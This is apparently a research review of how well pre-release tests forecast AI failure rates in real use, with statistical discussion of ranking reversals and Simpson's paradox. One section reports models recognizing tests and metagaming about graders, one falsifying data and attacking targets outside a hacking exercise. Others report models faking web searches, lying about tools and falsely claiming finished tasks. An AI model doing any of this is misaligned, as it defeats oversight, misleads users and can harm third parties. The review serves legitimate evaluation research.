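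The focus on large real changes also favors simulation. A developer deciding whether to release a model knows how large a change the test predicts, but not how large the real change will be. Among cases where the test result changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 10 of 12 (83%) and challenging prompts in 13 of 17 (76%), based on the published rates. This gap is much smaller than the one for large real changes, 92% against 54%.

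### Predicting the rate itself

Across the 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a rising straight line. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some failures are far more common than others, and any forecast that gets those differences roughly right will have a high correlation. GPT-5.4, for example, concealed uncertainty in about 247 of every 100,000 replies but gave unsafe help with self-harm in about 4. For this model, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming no change.

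The study mostly measures accuracy by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across the study's forecasts. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of 2. The geometric mean error was 1.75 for simulation and 1.80 for assuming no change.

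Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the assumption of no change, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were correct:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of failures among N replies. A lower score is better. Simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

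A few common failures largely determined that average. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies. Simulation predicted 127, and the assumption of no change gave 268. The model lied about tools in 207 of every 100,000 replies. Simulation predicted 198, and the assumption of no change gave 65.

In 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was more accurate than assuming the rate would stay the same. It was more accurate in only 3 of the other 9. The researchers point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made the assumption of no change hard to beat. But that assumption is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the 11 categories with large changes, and nobody knows before release which rates will change.

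Simulation did better in the comparison with challenging prompts, with the lower score in 6 of 9 categories. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers revised their work. The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if neither method were really better.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Better than no change | p-value | Better than challenging prompts | p-value |
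|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The final corrections removed a programming error that had made the forecasts from challenging prompts less accurate. The researchers had seen the outcomes by then, so they do not treat the last result as confirmation of their hypothesis. The forecasts they made before the release were not significantly more accurate than either rival forecast.

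Challenging prompts gave especially poor forecasts when models stopped failing on them. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the challenging prompts about nonviolent wrongdoing, so the fitted line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies in use, while the actual rate was 11.4. For harassment, however, the forecast from challenging prompts was 47.6 per 100,000, closer to the actual 63.4 than the forecast of 36.5 from simulation.

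There is also no single factor for converting a failure rate on challenging prompts into a failure rate in use. GPT-5.4's rate on challenging prompts was about 60 times its rate in use for sexual content, 330 times for harassment and 1,200 times for graphic violence. Applying the harassment ratio to graphic violence would give an estimate almost four times the actual rate in use.

### Why one forecast was wrong by a factor of 21

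The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, the fake web searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, those rates amount to about 12 and about 250 cases. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate rose. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have underestimated the rate by a factor of 3.2, compared with about 21 for the simulation.

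Williams and colleagues split each error into two parts, one caused by changes in the prompts and the other by differences between the simulation and the real product. Changes in the prompts account for a factor of at most about 2.5, so for calculator hacking, differences between the simulation and the product must account for a factor of at least 8.

The same was true of the largest errors overall. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the simulated replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT and which they have since replaced. Tools add another difficulty, because a web search run months later can return different results, which may change the model's behavior.

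The two causes of error can also cancel out. If a failure is half as common on old prompts as on new ones, but an unrealistic simulation doubles its rate, the forecast will be right by luck. An accurate forecast for one release is therefore weak evidence that the next will be accurate.

OpenAI has since checked a newer version of the simulation by having GPT-5.5 answer its own users' prompts again. The GPT-5.6 card reports a median error of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct. Chance could explain most of the content errors, but not several of the conduct errors. The check shows how closely the simulation reproduces the product, but not how well it predicts a new model's behavior.

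Even a perfect simulation would have to predict a failure rate that changes over time. Rates often varied more while one model was in use than between models, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation must be chance. GPT-5.2's failure rate for self-harm, for example, was about 5 per 100,000, or only one or two failures a week in the researchers' sample. Still, a failure rate for "GPT-5.2 in use" is an average over particular weeks, and an evaluator who chose different weeks could find a different rate.

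### Using old public conversations instead

Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tested WildChat, the public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The failure rates predicted from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those predicted from recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate in use 63.9% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing.

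These are fairly good results for such old conversations. The people in WildChat were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could do much less than the GPT-5 models. They had also agreed to make their chats public, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects.

Sheahan and Carroll describe the same approach in a blog post but report somewhat larger errors, averaging about 3. For misaligned conduct, the error was 3.6 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when it could not, compared with 2.5 and 3.1 in the paper. They explain that they included more models than the paper did. The blog post adds o3 and GPT-5 to the paper's three models. It also uses a slightly different list of failures, which includes help with biological threats.

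The figures without access to reasoning are the ones relevant to outsiders, because AI companies generally don't reveal their models' full reasoning. Without that access, accuracy fell modestly on average but much more for some failures. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled. A grader who sees only a confident answer may not be able to tell that the model had doubts.

WildChat was least useful for failures that arise when a model uses tools to work through a task. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their eight kinds of misaligned behavior in this group, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

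The 37-fold larger errors for this group are hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 for misaligned conduct. An error measured as a ratio can't be below 1, so errors 37 times larger must average at least 37. The two figures are probably different kinds of average, because a few enormous errors can raise an ordinary mean much more than a geometric mean. If so, predictions for these failures may often be reasonable but are occasionally wrong by a factor of hundreds, and an outside evaluator couldn't tell which predictions were wrong.

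### When a model recognizes a test

Failure rates on two sets of prompts can also differ because the model recognizes one of them as a test. Suppose a model would fail on 20% of a set of difficult prompts if it took them for real requests, but on only 5% when it recognizes them as a test. If it recognizes 80% of them, the measured failure rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

Someone who compared this 8% with the model's failure rate in use would underestimate how difficult the prompts are, because the difference between the two rates would reflect both the prompts and the model's behavior under test.

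Many tests are easy to recognize. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all transcripts from traditional tests when researchers asked it to sort them from real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to save code in a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

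A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one when nobody asks. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They separately looked for what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is any reasoning about how people would grade or monitor the model's work.

| Source of the prompts | Labeled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
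|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The table does not show how much recognition changed the failure rates. The researchers also had a language model read the written reasoning and rate from 0 to 100 how strongly metagaming had influenced each decision. The average rating was about 50 for the tests of deception and 73 for the tests of cheating, but below 0.1 for real conversations. But a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behavior. A more direct experiment would give the model the same requests with and without the clues that suggest a test.

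OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are not in the table, come from real conversations, and OpenAI writes that tests drawn from real traffic do not have this problem. If that is right, recognition explains little of the gap between challenging prompts and ordinary use. It is more likely to affect comparisons between invented scenarios and ordinary use.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the measured failure rate can be too low or too high. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* contains a possible example of a rate that is too low. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low failure rates were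 not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the test overstates how often it would attack real ones. The institute has not established whether that is the case.

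Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested in deployment simulations too. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 employee coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Automated monitoring flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's better result, although the models may also have recognized tests without writing it down.

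### How far the results apply

All these forecasts concern one developer's models and users, so forecasts for another company could have larger errors. The 27 comparisons between simulation and challenging prompts come from only three releases. A peculiarity of one release could affect several categories at once, so these comparisons provide less evidence than 27 independent ones would.

Another limitation is that the researchers used the same language model, with the same instructions, to grade the simulated replies and the real ones. If the model consistently labeled harmless jokes as harassment, both failure rates would be too high, but the forecast could still look accurate. The study therefore tests whether simulation predicts the failure rate later measured with the same grader. How well that rate reflects the harmful replies users received depends on the grader's accuracy.

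OpenAI also has some evidence from coding agents. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it simulated employees' coding tasks and predicted that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that monitoring of employees' real use found increases similar in size to those predicted. This is encouraging because tool use was a major problem in the ChatGPT study, but it is a single comparison within the same company.

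Simulating such tasks realistically takes a lot of extra information. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools and asked a second model to pick the real transcript from a pair. At first, the second model chose the simulated transcript only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the imitator had access to the original transcript, the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. For Sol and Astra, the figure was about 42%.

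Other companies also simulate conversations before release, though not always to forecast failure rates. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents. A batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed problems such as failed tool calls. Nubank uses simulation to find faults and improve its agents before customers see them, but decides whether to deploy them based on results with real customers. This supports using simulation to find failures, but gives less evidence about whether simulated failure rates match real ones.

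Another developer could repeat OpenAI's study with its own models and conversations. This would be especially useful for testing WildChat, because its conversations came from people using OpenAI's models and may predict failures less well for other companies' products. Outside researchers can make the predictions, but only the developer can check them by measuring the real failure rates.

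## Whether comparisons between models reverse when the prompts change

Many decisions depend more on which of two models fails less often than on their exact failure rates. A test that overstates both rates by a factor of 300 can still support such a decision if it puts the models in the right order. But changing the prompts or their mix can change which model has the lower failure rate, which is called a reversal here. Reversals can occur because the models have different strengths, or because they received different mixes of prompts.

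### When each model is better on one group

Suppose model A fails on 1% of everyday prompts and 30% of hard ones, while model B fails on 2% and 20%. The table shows their overall failure rates as the share of hard prompts grows.

| Share of hard prompts | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.29% | 2.18% | A |
| 5% | 2.45% | 2.90% | A |
| 9.1% (1/11) | 3.64% | 3.64% | Tie |
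| 20% | 6.80% | 5.60% | B |
| 50% | 15.50% | 11.00% | B |

If h is the share of hard prompts, A's failure rate minus B's, in percentage points, is

−1 × (1 − h) + 10 × h = 11h − 1.

The two models have equal failure rates when h, the share of hard prompts, is 1/11. A is better when the share is smaller, and B is better when it is larger. In general, if A leads by e points on everyday prompts and B leads by d points on hard ones, B overtakes A when hard prompts make up more than e/(e + d) of the mix.

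A developer who tested both models on equal numbers of everyday and hard prompts would choose B. But at a school where 1% of the pupils' prompts are hard, B would produce 69% more failures than A.

With more than two groups, the difference between the models' overall failure rates is the sum of their differences in each group, weighted by the groups' shares. If A has the lower rate in every group, it has the lower overall rate under any mix. If A has the lower rate in one group and B in another, which model has the lower overall rate depends on the mix. A reader who has the group rates can therefore check whether a reversal is possible without knowing the mix. Even when one is possible, a rough estimate of the mix may be enough to choose a model. For example, someone who expects between 1% and 5% of prompts to be hard can choose A.

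### When one model is better on every group

A model can also have a lower failure rate than another model on every group of prompts but a higher rate overall. This is called Simpson's paradox, and it can happen only when the two models receive different mixes of prompts.

| | Everyday prompts | Hard prompts | Share of hard prompts received | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 20% | 50% | 10.5% |
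| Model B | 2% | 25% | 10% | 4.3% |

Model A fails less often than Model B on both kinds of prompt, but its overall failure rate is more than twice B's because half of the prompts it was given are hard.

The same thing happened early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of people with confirmed infections died in Italy than in China, although the share was larger in China within every age group, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). The overall figures therefore depended on the ages of the infected people as well as how dangerous the disease was at each age.

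The paradox cannot occur when both models face the same prompts in the same shares. Write a_g and b_g for the failure rates of A and B in group g, and w_g for the group's share of the prompts. The overall difference is then

Σ w_g a_g − Σ w_g b_g = Σ w_g (a_g − b_g).

If A fails less often than B in every group, every a_g − b_g is negative. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the weighted sum is also negative, and A fails less often overall.

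When the shares differ, this proof no longer works. If u_g is group g's share of A's prompts and v_g its share of B's, the difference splits into two parts:

Σ u_g a_g − Σ v_g b_g = Σ v_g (a_g − b_g) + Σ (u_g − v_g) a_g.

The first sum compares the models on B's mix of prompts, and the second measures the effect of giving A a different mix. In the example, the first sum is −1.4 percentage points, which means A fails less often than B on the same mix. The second is +7.6 points, so A's overall failure rate is 6.2 points higher than B's.

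Different mixes of prompts do not always produce the paradox. A model's overall failure rate always lies between its lowest and highest group rates, so if A's rate on its worst group were below B's rate on its best group, A would be better overall whatever prompts each model received. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which randomly generated data showed a reversal at most about 3% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to how often reversals occur for AI models in use, because people often have reasons to send different prompts to different models.

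On an ordinary benchmark, every model answers every question, so the shares are equal. They can differ in at least three other situations:

- **Live traffic.** Customers who pay for a more capable model may give it harder work. Two models released at different times may also face different questions because people's interests have changed.
- **Routing.** Some products use a router, a program that sends each prompt to one of several models. If it sends hard prompts to the best model, that model's failure rate may be the highest.
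- **Exclusions.** Evaluators sometimes leave out prompts on which a model timed out or gave a reply that the grader could not read. If one model times out mostly on hard prompts, the remaining prompts will be easier for that model than for its rival.

Excluding prompts can create the paradox even when both models start with the same set. Suppose an evaluator gives A and B 500 everyday and 500 hard prompts, and B times out on 400 of the hard ones. If the evaluator drops those 400 from B's results, B fails on 10 everyday prompts and 25 of the remaining 100 hard ones, a rate of 5.8%. A finishes all 1,000 prompts and fails on 10.5%. On the 600 prompts that both models finished, A would fail on about 4.2%, if the remaining hard prompts are typical. Counting B's timeouts as failures would raise its rate to 43.5%.

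### Passing or failing a fixed limit

A regulator or customer may compare each model with a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 5%. Model A from the last example, which fails on 1% of everyday and 20% of hard prompts, meets it as long as hard prompts make up less than 21% of the mix. Model B meets it up to 13%. In general, the share of hard prompts at which a model reaches a limit T is

(T − everyday rate) / (hard rate − everyday rate).

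Changing the mix of prompts can therefore change whether a model meets the limit, even when it can't change how the model ranks against others. If the regulator applied the limit to the rates in the table, it would approve B at 4.3% and reject A at 10.5%, although A fails less often on both kinds of prompt. A company could also bring A under the limit by routing hard prompts elsewhere, without improving the model.

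A regulator could avoid this by applying the limit to each group separately. If a model's failure rate is below 5% in every group, it will be below 5% under any mix of those groups. This requirement is much stricter, and neither A nor B would meet it.

### When to compare within groups

In the router example, it seems obvious that we should trust the group rates. Statisticians found it surprisingly hard to explain why, because in other cases the overall rates are better.

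Edward Simpson described both kinds of case in 1951. In his medical example, 8 of 13 treated men recovered, compared with 4 of 7 untreated men. Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients recovered, compared with 2 of 5 untreated patients. Treatment was associated with better recovery among both men and women, but overall half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered. Women recovered less often than men, and they made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated patients. Simpson thought a treatment that helped both men and women was clearly of some use.

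His other example used a deck of cards. Two features of the cards were unrelated in the full deck but became related once the cards were divided by whether they had paint. Both features affected which cards had paint, so dividing the deck created a pattern that was not evidence of how the features were related. Here Simpson preferred the combined figures.

Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, used the same numbers in two examples. The group rates gave the right answer when the numbers were for patients divided by sex, but the overall rates did when they were for plants of two colors divided by height. The numbers alone therefore could not show which rates to use. Lindley and Novick based the choice on exchangeability, which is roughly whether a new case can be treated as another member of a given group of earlier cases.

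Pearl (2013) argued in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* that the difference between the stories is causal. A treatment doesn't change a patient's sex, but a plant's color is related to its height because the kind of plant affects how tall it grows. Dividing the plants by height would therefore remove part of the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

Pearl's rule, called the back-door criterion, starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the router example, an arrow runs from the choice of model to failure, which is the effect to be measured. The difficulty of the prompt has arrows to both the choice of model and failure, so it links them even if the models are equally good. Comparing the models separately on easy and hard prompts blocks this misleading link. For a single grouping feature, Pearl's rule has two conditions:

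- The choice of model must not affect the feature.
- Dividing the data by the feature must block every misleading link that runs through a cause of the choice of model.

A prompt's topic usually meets the first condition, because the user chooses the topic before the model replies. The length of a conversation may not meet it, because a model that gives unclear answers makes people ask more follow-up questions. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 1,000 similar requests to each of two models and counts the conversations that contain a serious error.

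| | Short conversations | Long conversations | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 18 of 900 (2%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |
| Model D | 5 of 500 (1%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) |

Model C is the better choice because its overall failure rate is lower, even though D has the lower rate in both short and long conversations. The evaluator assigned the requests at random, so the overall rates give a fair comparison. C settles most requests quickly, so only the most difficult ones become long conversations. D turns many easier requests into long conversations, which lowers its failure rate in that group.

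Evaluators can group conversations by length if they measure it before the tested model replies. In deployment simulation, for instance, two new models can answer the same past conversations. Neither model affected the length of those conversations, so separating short ones from long ones does not bias the comparison of failure rates.

Checking that a feature came first is not always enough, though. Suppose some of a company's offices use model A and others use model B, and employees join a discussion forum either because their office encourages it or because their work is hard. If only the offices with model A encourage membership, the forum members who use model B will mostly be people with hard work. Model B will then look worse among members than it is, even if the offices do similar work overall. The evaluator should therefore not compare the models among forum members only, even though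 the models had no effect on who joined.

Adjusting for more features does not automatically give the right comparison. Pearl gives the example of a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't. Smokers could have lower grades within every age group, but higher grades again after the researcher also adjusts for parents' income. The researcher has to use knowledge of how the data arose to decide which features to include.

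Pearl also proves a version of the result for equal shares. If an action improves the outcome in every group, it must improve the outcome overall, as long as it doesn't change the groups' shares. Replacing one model with another can break this condition. When a company switches to a better model, its employees may start giving it harder tasks, which may raise the overall failure rate. The company can then use the group rates to tell which model is better at a given task, and the overall rate to tell how many failures it will have to deal with after the switch.

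### How often the order changes with the subject

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 existing tests. Software labels each question by subject, the skill it requires and whether it concerns a particular culture. The researchers tested 15 models with downloadable weights on about 33,000 English questions. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) changed order between the Science questions and the Art & Sports questions. A typical model's best and worst ranks across subjects were five places apart.

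Even models with almost the same overall score had different strengths. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by no more than 5 percentage points, the median difference was 1.24 points. Within individual subjects, a typical pair differed by an average of 4.7 points.

The researchers also drew 100 test sets of 1,000 questions with each of four methods. They sampled at random, sampled by subject, or copied the subject mix of a popular evaluation, either MixEval or Chatbot Arena. A model's average accuracy varied between methods by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 points in Korean. When the researchers compared each model's ranks under every pair of methods, the differences were statistically significant in 53.3% of comparisons in English and 54.4% in Korean.

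With 100 test sets for each method, a small shift in a model's typical rank can be statistically significant, and more test sets would make even smaller shifts significant. The broad order of the models could stay much the same despite such shifts, so these percentages do not mean that half of the rankings reversed.

A specialized test may lead a buyer to choose a different model. The researchers built one for an English legal chatbot, using questions that required legal knowledge, reasoning and written answers. Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first and the smaller Qwen3-30B second on a general test with balanced subjects, but they swapped places on the legal test. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two models stayed the same, but Qwen3-30B fell from third place to below fifth. The legal reversal involved two neighboring models, so the ranks alone are not enough to tell whether the change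 was larger than chance would produce.

The subject mix can also distort comparisons between languages. Science and technology questions make up 76.1% of the Korean version of MMLU, while more than half of the English version covers the humanities and social sciences. Because the overall scores come from different mixes of subjects, as in Simpson's paradox, a model that scores lower in Korean may be worse at Korean, worse at science, or both.

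### Separating reversals from chance

If two models are equally good, their ranking will still appear to reverse between two separate groups of prompts about half the time, by chance alone. To establish a reversal, an evaluator needs good evidence that model A is better in one group and that model B is better in the other, not just a significant difference in one group and none in the other.

For the models in the first example, the 1-point difference on everyday prompts is much harder to detect than the 10-point difference on hard ones. If the models' failures are unrelated, the evaluator would need about 2,300 everyday prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the first difference, and about 290 hard prompts to have the same chance of detecting the second.

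The share of hard prompts at which the models' order reverses is also uncertain. After a test with 1,000 prompts of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference between the models on everyday prompts would run from about zero to 2 percentage points. Even if the difference on hard prompts were known exactly, the share could be anywhere from about zero to 17%.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how many questions a test needs when both models answer the same ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number is about

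(2.8 σ / δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scores on a question. If two models get different results on 20% of the questions and their overall scores differ by 1 point, the test needs about 15,700 questions. If they get different results on only 5%, it needs about 3,900.

Kotawala applied this standard to five open models on four tests. In 11 of the 40 comparisons, the difference between the models was too small for the size of the test. These 11 included all seven differences of 2 points or less and none of the 23 above 5 points. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, four of the nine differences between models ranked next to each other were too small, even though the test has about 12,000 questions.

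The number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for differences between subjects. The models in fourth and fifth place, for example, were 6.6 points apart. If all questions were independent, 432 questions would be enough to detect that difference. But the difference came mainly from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions. The gap was large on this test's 14 subjects, but it might be quite different on a test with other subjects.

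### Near-tied models

Zheng and Yang (2026) compared reversals in model rankings with a chance baseline in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* They looked for questions on which particular families of models, such as Llama or Qwen, did better or worse than expected from their results on other questions. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families and weighted them to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty levels.

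The researchers split the models into two halves by the account that had published them, to avoid choosing questions that happened to suit the models being compared. They chose questions using one half and scored the other, then swapped the halves. For comparison, they also drew 1,000 random question sets of the same length, with the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order on the selected questions. The table covers the pairs whose original scores were within 1 percentage point of each other.

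| Test | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on the selected questions | Reversed on random questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

If the original order of two models did not predict their order on the selected questions, about half of the pairs would reverse. Near-tied pairs on MMLU-Pro came close to that rate. Selecting questions at random reversed far fewer pairs on four of the five tests, so having fewer questions explains only part of the effect on those four. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, chance explains all of it.

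The weighting kept the mix of subjects and difficulty nearly constant, so features that evaluators seldom report must have caused most of the extra reversals. Zheng and Yang could not identify those features. Two language models labeled a sample of the questions by content. They were not told which questions favored particular model families, and their labels showed no consistent difference. No family benefited on every test.

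Zheng and Yang selected questions for their effect on differences between families, so their results do not show how often an ordinary change of prompts reverses the ranking of near-tied models. Zheng and Yang do not claim that the selected questions make a better test.

### Hidden differences between questions

The simple mixed model described earlier rules out reversals by assumption, because a more capable model has a better chance on every question. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used a method that allows them. It places AI models and questions on a map and subtracts the distance between them:

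ln(p/(1−p)) = capability + easiness − distance.

A model therefore does relatively well on questions near it on the map. The researchers applied the method to the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard.

Two of the models, versions of Phi and DeepSeek, gave 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, a difference of only 14. But on 2,158 questions, one model was right and the other wrong. By Kotawala's formula, it would take about 500,000 questions to establish which is better overall. The differences on individual tasks were much clearer. Phi answered 92.0% of questions about the order of adjectives correctly, compared with DeepSeek's 56.0%. On questions about geometric shapes, DeepSeek led 55.6% to 21.6%. Each task had 250 questions, so chance could not plausibly explain either difference.

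Some models' scores depended on which answer was correct. In the task "Web of Lies", models judge whether a person is telling the truth. A model called BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite, and scored slightly higher only because the test had six more questions with the answer "No".

Luo and colleagues estimated how much such patterns contributed to each model's score, then removed that contribution. Phi fell from 396th to 814th place, DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th, and the median model moved 61 places. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate. In a separate experiment with 17 models, a similar adjustment made the ranking agree less with one based on scoring the full text of the answers instead of their letters.

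*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) reports that rewording can also change which model does better. The study gave nine models true mathematical statements, reworded in up to eight ways, and asked whether each was true. When the rewording reversed the order of a comparison, such as changing "√x ≥ 0" to "0 ≤ √x", Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the time and GPT-4o never failed. When the rewording replaced a term with its definition, such as "prime" with "has exactly two positive divisors", GPT-4o failed 10.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 6.0% of the time. No model was best on every kind of rewording.

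The evidence for this reversal is weak. The smallest groups contained only 24 and 26 items, so 16.7% probably represents at most four failures, and Thomas and Thomas advise caution about these groups. On a larger set of theorems, Claude Sonnet's rate for reordered comparisons was 8.3%. The difference between 10.0% and 6.0% would be two failures in 50.

They also found that errors in a test can change how models rank on it. Among 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a published test of mathematical reasoning, they identified four rewordings that had changed the problem's meaning. GPT-4o had given the expected answer to three of them, while Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3 had given it to none. Removing the four groups with these rewordings moved GPT-4o from second to fourth place among four models. Only one or two groups separated GPT-4o from the next model both before and after the correction,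 so neither order is well established.

### Two very different tests with nearly the same ranking

Very different prompts can also produce almost the same ranking of models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 conversations from WildChat, and GPT-5.4 flagged replies containing any behavior it judged misaligned. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for serious misconduct such as deception or resistance to oversight.

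Both methods were used on 11 of the same models, and they gave the same order for 53 of the 55 possible pairs, even though their prompts had little in common. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Petri's conversations are longer and are designed to provoke rare and dangerous behavior.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri, and are unsure which is right. WildChat may measure a broad tendency to behave safely that also affects how models act when the stakes are high. If so, ordinary conversations could help predict which models are more dangerous. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. Both methods would then measure a model's general quality, and their agreement would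 be weak evidence about serious misconduct.

Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge instead had little effect on the WildChat ranking, changing the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs of models. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges might favor OpenAI's replies. The researchers also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates, so a few may be mismatched.

The agreement is easier to reconcile with frequent reversals elsewhere if the models differed widely in overall quality. Both methods showed models improving over time, so many of the 55 pairs may have compared an older model with a clearly better one. Zheng and Yang likewise found few reversals among all pairs but many among nearly tied pairs. The ranking in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* also stayed the same under all three weightings, although Siska and colleagues found that different weightings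 changed some rankings.

Agreement was also weaker for specific failures. Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models on each of 18 kinds of failure. The rankings from WildChat and from real use had an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.97 between WildChat and Petri. A company choosing between two recent models based on one kind of failure, such as lying about tool use, therefore has less reason to trust a ranking from other prompts.

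Researchers could test the two explanations by ranking the models only on Petri's most serious failures. If that ranking still matched WildChat's, ordinary conversations would be a useful guide to behavior in high-stakes situations. If it did not, common faults would be the more likely reason for the original agreement.

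## What to conclude when groups of prompts overlap or contain few tests

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest group with reliable statistics. The rule gives no clear answer when the narrowest group contains only a few tests, or when a prompt belongs to two groups with different failure rates and neither group contains the other. Statisticians have standard ways to handle small groups. For overlapping groups, philosophers have proposed methods whose results can differ by a factor of 40.

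### When the narrower group has few tests

Suppose a chatbot fails on 60 of 3,000 health questions, a rate of 2%. Only 40 of the questions are about medicines for children, and the chatbot fails on two of those, a rate of 5%. Which rate should a parent use when asking the chatbot about a child's medicine?

The simplest 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 typical errors. For the children's questions it runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which never goes below zero, contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96√(p(1−p)/n) of the measured rate. Its error is calculated from p instead of from the unreliable measured rate. It runs from 1.4% to 16.5% for the children's questions and from 1.6% to 2.6% for all the health questions. The model could therefore fail several times as often on the children's questions as on the rest,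 or slightly less often. If the true rate for the children's questions were 2%, there would still be a 19% chance of two or more failures in 40 tests.

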